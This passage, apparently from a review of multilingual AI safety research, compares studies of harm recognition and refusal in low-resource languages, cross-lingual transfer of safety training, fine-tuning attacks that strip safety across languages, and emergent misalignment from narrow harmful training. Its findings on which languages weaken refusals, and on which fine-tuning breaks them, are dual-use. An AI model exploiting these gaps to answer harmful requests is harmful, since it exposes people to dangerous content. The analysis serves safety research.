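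The machine translations are a third possible explanation. Ivanova could check them only by drawing on Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Farsi is very close to Tajik, but neither Russian nor Turkish is as helpful for checking Bashkir. If the translation made a harmful request unclear, the model would have less harm to recognise, and answering it would be less of a failure.

When Ivanova added the English direction, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in both languages when given the right signal. This doesn't show that it recognised the harm by itself, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

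### Ranking against clustering

The three main studies seem to disagree about whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages, but they examined different languages and measured recognition differently.

| | Wang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Ivanova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the comparison of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | The same three | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Languages with the least text | Yoruba | Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili, Yoruba | Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba |
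| Measure of separation | Clustering (silhouette) | Ranking along one direction (AUC) | Clustering (silhouette) |
| Result | Weaker outside English | Well above chance everywhere | Very weak in all three |

Prompts that cluster poorly can still be ranked correctly by harmfulness, so poor clusters don't rule out that the model recognizes harm. In the invented example above, the Swahili prompts have a perfect ranking but a much lower silhouette score than the English ones. The two measures can differ far more with real vectors, which contain thousands of numbers, most of which reflect a prompt's subject, length and wording. Two harmful prompts about different crimes may therefore be far apart overall, which lowers the silhouette score, even if both extend equally far along the harmfulness direction.

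A good ranking doesn't prove that the model recognizes harm either. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful prompts from safety tests and their harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions. A direction that only detected talk of weapons or fraud would rank these prompts well, even if the model couldn't tell a request to commit fraud from a request to prevent it.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a stricter test, matching each harmless prompt to a harmful one in structure and length. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a third model, they could still detect harm well in languages with a moderate amount of text, but in Yoruba and Zulu their results approached chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues measured Yoruba in earlier layers, so both results could be right if the harm signal exists there and then fades. In that case, the signal would fade too early to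 affect the reply.

The studies also disagree about how often the failure occurs. For Yoruba prompts from the same collection, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B answered 56.6% of the harmful requests, while Aziz and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 33.4%. The second figure should be larger, because it also counts garbled replies. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English before an automatic judge read them, while Aziz and colleagues had their judge read the Yoruba.

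Part of the dispute is over terminology. If harmful Swahili prompts produce a harm signal half as strong as English ones do, one researcher may call this weak recognition and another recognition without action. The practical fix depends on whether harmful and harmless Swahili prompts overlap in signal strength. If they don't, a lower threshold will restore refusals without blocking harmless requests. If they overlap heavily, no threshold can do both, and the model needs to learn more about the language.

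By that standard, much of the failure in languages such as Swahili and Khmer is repairable, especially in Gemma. It is unclear whether the same is true of Bashkir and Tajik, where the evidence comes from clustering in a single model. Measuring the ranking in those two languages, with matched prompts checked by native speakers, would show whether the model lacks the information or fails to use it.

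The answer may also differ between models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find safety features, which predicted harmful or harmless replies in eight languages, and compared them with features that identify the language of a prompt. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions, so changing the safety features could also change the language of the reply. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds were largely separate.

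Gemma also refused most often in low-resource languages. A refusal mechanism that depends less on the language of the prompt might well fail less often when the language changes. But this compares only three models, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied languages with far more text than Amharic or Yoruba. Gemma may also just be better at the low-resource languages than the other two models.

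## Does safety training in one language carry over to the others?

Comparing how a finished model internally processes prompts in different languages shows how similar its refusal mechanism is across them. Training tests more directly whether the languages share that mechanism, because researchers can change the model's behaviour in one language and check the others. If a model learns from English examples alone to stop producing insults, and also stops in Korean, the insults in both languages probably depend on something shared.

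If only the English responses change, the result is harder to interpret, because the Korean insults may have a separate source or Korean prompts may activate the shared mechanism differently. Training can also make a model worse at everything, so researchers have to check that it hasn't lost its other abilities.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of about 24,600 English prompts. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to elicit toxic text, and collected 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

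| Model | Parameters adjusted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted so few of their parameters. The models' text became somewhat less fluent, but the larger BLOOM did about as well as before on knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. A general loss of ability therefore can't easily explain the drop in toxicity.

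To find the cause, Li and colleagues examined mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a vector back to it, so the neurons in one layer together contribute

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the residual stream and kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to. The function σ turns the match between them into the neuron's activity, aⱼ. The vector vⱼ makes certain tokens more likely.

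Using English text, Li and colleagues found that 36 of 196,608 neurons were active on toxic prompts and had vectors that pointed towards toxicity. Several of these vectors promoted words with similar meanings in different languages, such as the English, Spanish and Russian words for "sex". Toxic prompts in many other languages activated the same neurons. They call this dual multilinguality, because both the patterns that activate the neurons and the words the neurons promote span several languages.

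When the researchers turned these 36 neurons down without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had also reduced the neurons' activity in every language. This is good evidence that the languages share a source of toxicity, although the training adjusted the whole model and may have worked through other neurons too.

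In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic. Across languages, the reduction correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's vectors could match a sentence to its English translation. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training carries over better when a language's representations are closer to those of English. The four languages also had the least training text of the 17. This shortage may matter more than how much the languages differ from English, since Czech is related to English and uses the Latin alphabet.

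### Political opinions

A model may express the same political opinion in two languages because both draw on a single learned opinion or because it learned the opinion separately in each. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used English-only training to test which was the case. They first asked 15 models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match users with parties. They kept the six models whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. These models' opinions differed little between languages. One exception was that they favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

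The researchers then trained Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on statements from English-language party manifestos, making a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each. The models' opinions moved in the intended direction by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-leaning Llama's opinion on expanding the welfare state. In the training data, agreeing was the preferred answer as often as disagreeing, so the models can't have learned merely to say yes or no.

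This supports a shared source for the change, but Weeber and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. The tests could also have missed small differences between languages, because some policy issues had fewer than 20 statements. And a model's opinions can shift in the same way across languages without being the same in every language, as Llama 4's votes on the Swiss referendums showed.

The result may not extend beyond well-documented Western languages. Weeber and colleagues say that results might differ for languages such as Chinese and Arabic because the cultures and political systems differ. They expect languages with little training text to follow English, but they didn't test any. They also cite a 2024 paper by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova in which training changed a model's cultural values by different amounts across 12 Western and non-Western languages.

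### Losing safety in many languages

Damage to a model's safety can spread across languages in the same way. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, training them further on a small set of harmful examples in one language. Both models became much more willing to answer harmful requests in many other languages, but kept most of their general knowledge.

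To see whether this involved the same parameters in each language, the researchers calculated an importance score for every parameter:

importance = average of | change in the parameter × gradient of the error on harmful replies |

The change is how far the fine-tuning moved the parameter. The gradient measures how strongly that parameter affects the model's error on harmful replies in a given language. A parameter scores highly only if it moved and also matters for such replies. For each language, the researchers took the 20% of parameters with the highest scores and calculated

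overlap = number of parameters in both languages' sets / number in one set

Two random sets would overlap by 20%. For a stricter baseline, the researchers repeated the calculation with ordinary, harmless text.

| Model and language of fine-tuning | Overlap with four other languages | Overlap with harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, English | 62–91% | 36% |
| Qwen2 7B, Italian | 54–83% | 36% |
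| Qwen2 7B, Chinese | 50–85% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 99% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 67–69% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi | 67–71% | 51% |

The harmless baseline is more useful because all the scores for one fine-tuned model use the same parameter changes, so a parameter that changed a lot tends to rank highly in every language. The overlap between languages was still always higher than the overlap with harmless text. For the Llama model fine-tuned in French, though, the gap was only about 15 points, which is much weaker evidence than an overlap of 99% against 50%.

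Poppi and colleagues also tested whether the shared parameters affected behaviour. In Qwen2, changing only these parameters reproduced between 37% and 67% of the increase in harmful answers, depending on the language. But when these parameters were kept fixed, fine-tuning still weakened safety by changing other parameters, so safety doesn't depend on the shared ones alone.

Even harmless training data can weaken safety, and the effect is much less uniform. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on the same everyday questions and answers in nine languages. They then tested each model in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in. The table shows some results for the smallest models.

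| Share of harmful requests answered | English: before | After | Language of fine-tuning: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Fine-tuning in Hindi changed how all three models behaved in English, so some of its effects must carry over between the languages. It even harmed Gemma's English refusals more than fine-tuning in English did, which raised the share of harmful requests answered to 65.5%. But a single refusal mechanism that became weaker or stronger in every language can't by itself explain why Llama became less safe in English and safer in Hindi.

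Qwen's apparent improvement may only mean that the model was getting worse in general, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changed less.

### Misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution to the same training task.

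The general solution may use directions already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the residual stream that exist before the harmful training and are common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout the training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. If different languages also share such directions, harmful training in English should affect the model's behaviour in other languages.

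*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether training in one language affects behaviour in others. It fine-tunes the Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English data, then tests them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The models misbehaved in all eight languages, but the effect carried over more strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a common misalignment direction.

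This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, but it comes from one small family of models. The overlap could also reflect how well the models know each language. Emergent misalignment can also be sensitive to superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) reproduced the effect, but found that the apparently rapid recovery after good training largely disappeared when they controlled for reply length. Comparisons between languages need a similar control, because models may write longer replies in some languages than in others.

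### Teaching refusals in English

Refusal training carries over less reliably than training against toxic text. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared training on English refusals alone with training on the same refusals in several languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench-x and MultiJail, that three models answered, averaged across the languages tested.

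| Model and test | Before | English refusals only | English and translated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

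English-only safety training worked well for Llama, did little for Qwen and made Gemma much less safe. Poor transfer alone would not have made Gemma less safe in other languages, so the training must also have disrupted something. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training in English doesn't reliably carry over to other languages without some examples in those languages.

However, the training examples don't have to include every language. In another experiment, the researchers left one language at a time out of Llama's safety training and tested the model in it. When they left out Bengali, the share of harmful requests answered in that language fell from about 66–73% to 13–15%. Results also improved in Thai, Afrikaans, Korean and Nepali. When Bengali was included, the share fell further, to 1–6%. The starting figures are uncertain, because Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found only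 40–50% for the same model in Bengali on the same two tests in *Who Bridges Safety?*. But such a large improvement in a language absent from the safety training is good evidence that refusals partly depend on something the languages share.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this shared part by disabling neurons one at a time. They selected the neurons that strongly affected the model's output for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones, then compared each language's set with the English set. Disabling the neurons that a language shared with English increased the rate of harmful answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the rate by less than two points.

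Safety neurons that other languages don't share with English also seem to matter a great deal. Disabling each language's full set of safety neurons increased harmful answers by 26 to 37 points, on an average that included English. The researchers' conclusion that other languages rely strictly on the English-aligned neurons is therefore too strong.

Miao and colleagues examined connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised the rate of harmful answers in nine other languages by 10 to 59 percentage points, and languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with. On AdvBench-x, Qwen3 answered 91.7% of harmful requests with only the shared pathways disabled and 82.7% with each language's full set disabled. Disabling the full set may have made more of the replies unusable, so this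 method can't measure precisely how much of a language's safety depends on the shared pathways.

### One mechanism, triggered unevenly

Miao and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in languages with less text often fail to activate these pathways, even when the model understands the language. This would explain how training can carry over and still leave large gaps in refusal. In an invented example, suppose a model multiplies a harm signal by the strength of a refusal mechanism shared by all languages, and refuses if the result is above 6.

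| Language | Harm signal | Strength 1 | Strength 2, after safety training | Strength 0.5, after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 9: refuses | 18: refuses | 4.5: answers |
| Swahili | 4 | 4: answers | 8: refuses | 2: answers |
| Twi | 0.5 | 0.5: answers | 1: answers | 0.25: answers |

Safety training in English doubles the strength of the refusal mechanism for every language, but only Swahili gains new refusals. The signal in Twi is too weak to trigger a refusal even with the stronger mechanism. Damaging the mechanism removes refusals in every language that had them. Making it strong enough to produce refusals in Twi would also make the model refuse some harmless English requests, as would setting the threshold too low.

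Toxic text is different because it comes partly from the neurons that Li and colleagues found. Turning these neurons down reduces toxicity in any language that activates them, and the model doesn't have to recognise a request as harmful. This may be why English-only training worked more consistently against toxic text than for refusals.

The harm signal does seem to be very weak in some languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured it in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a harmfulness direction for each language, without scaling it to length 1, and measured how much of the English one remained:

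retained signal = 100% × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Here r is the unscaled direction for each language. A retained signal of 100% means harmful prompts move the vector as far along the English direction as they do in English, and a negative value means they move it the opposite way. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained signal was between −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture made little difference, so unfamiliar cultural references are probably not the main problem.

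These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who could rank harmful prompts above harmless ones much better than chance in Amharic and Swahili, also in Llama and Qwen2.5. A negative value for Amharic in Llama means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. The two studies used different prompts and calculated the direction differently, and Oppong and colleagues may have chosen a layer where the signal is weak. They didn't examine the models' replies, so their results don't show how often the models refuse.
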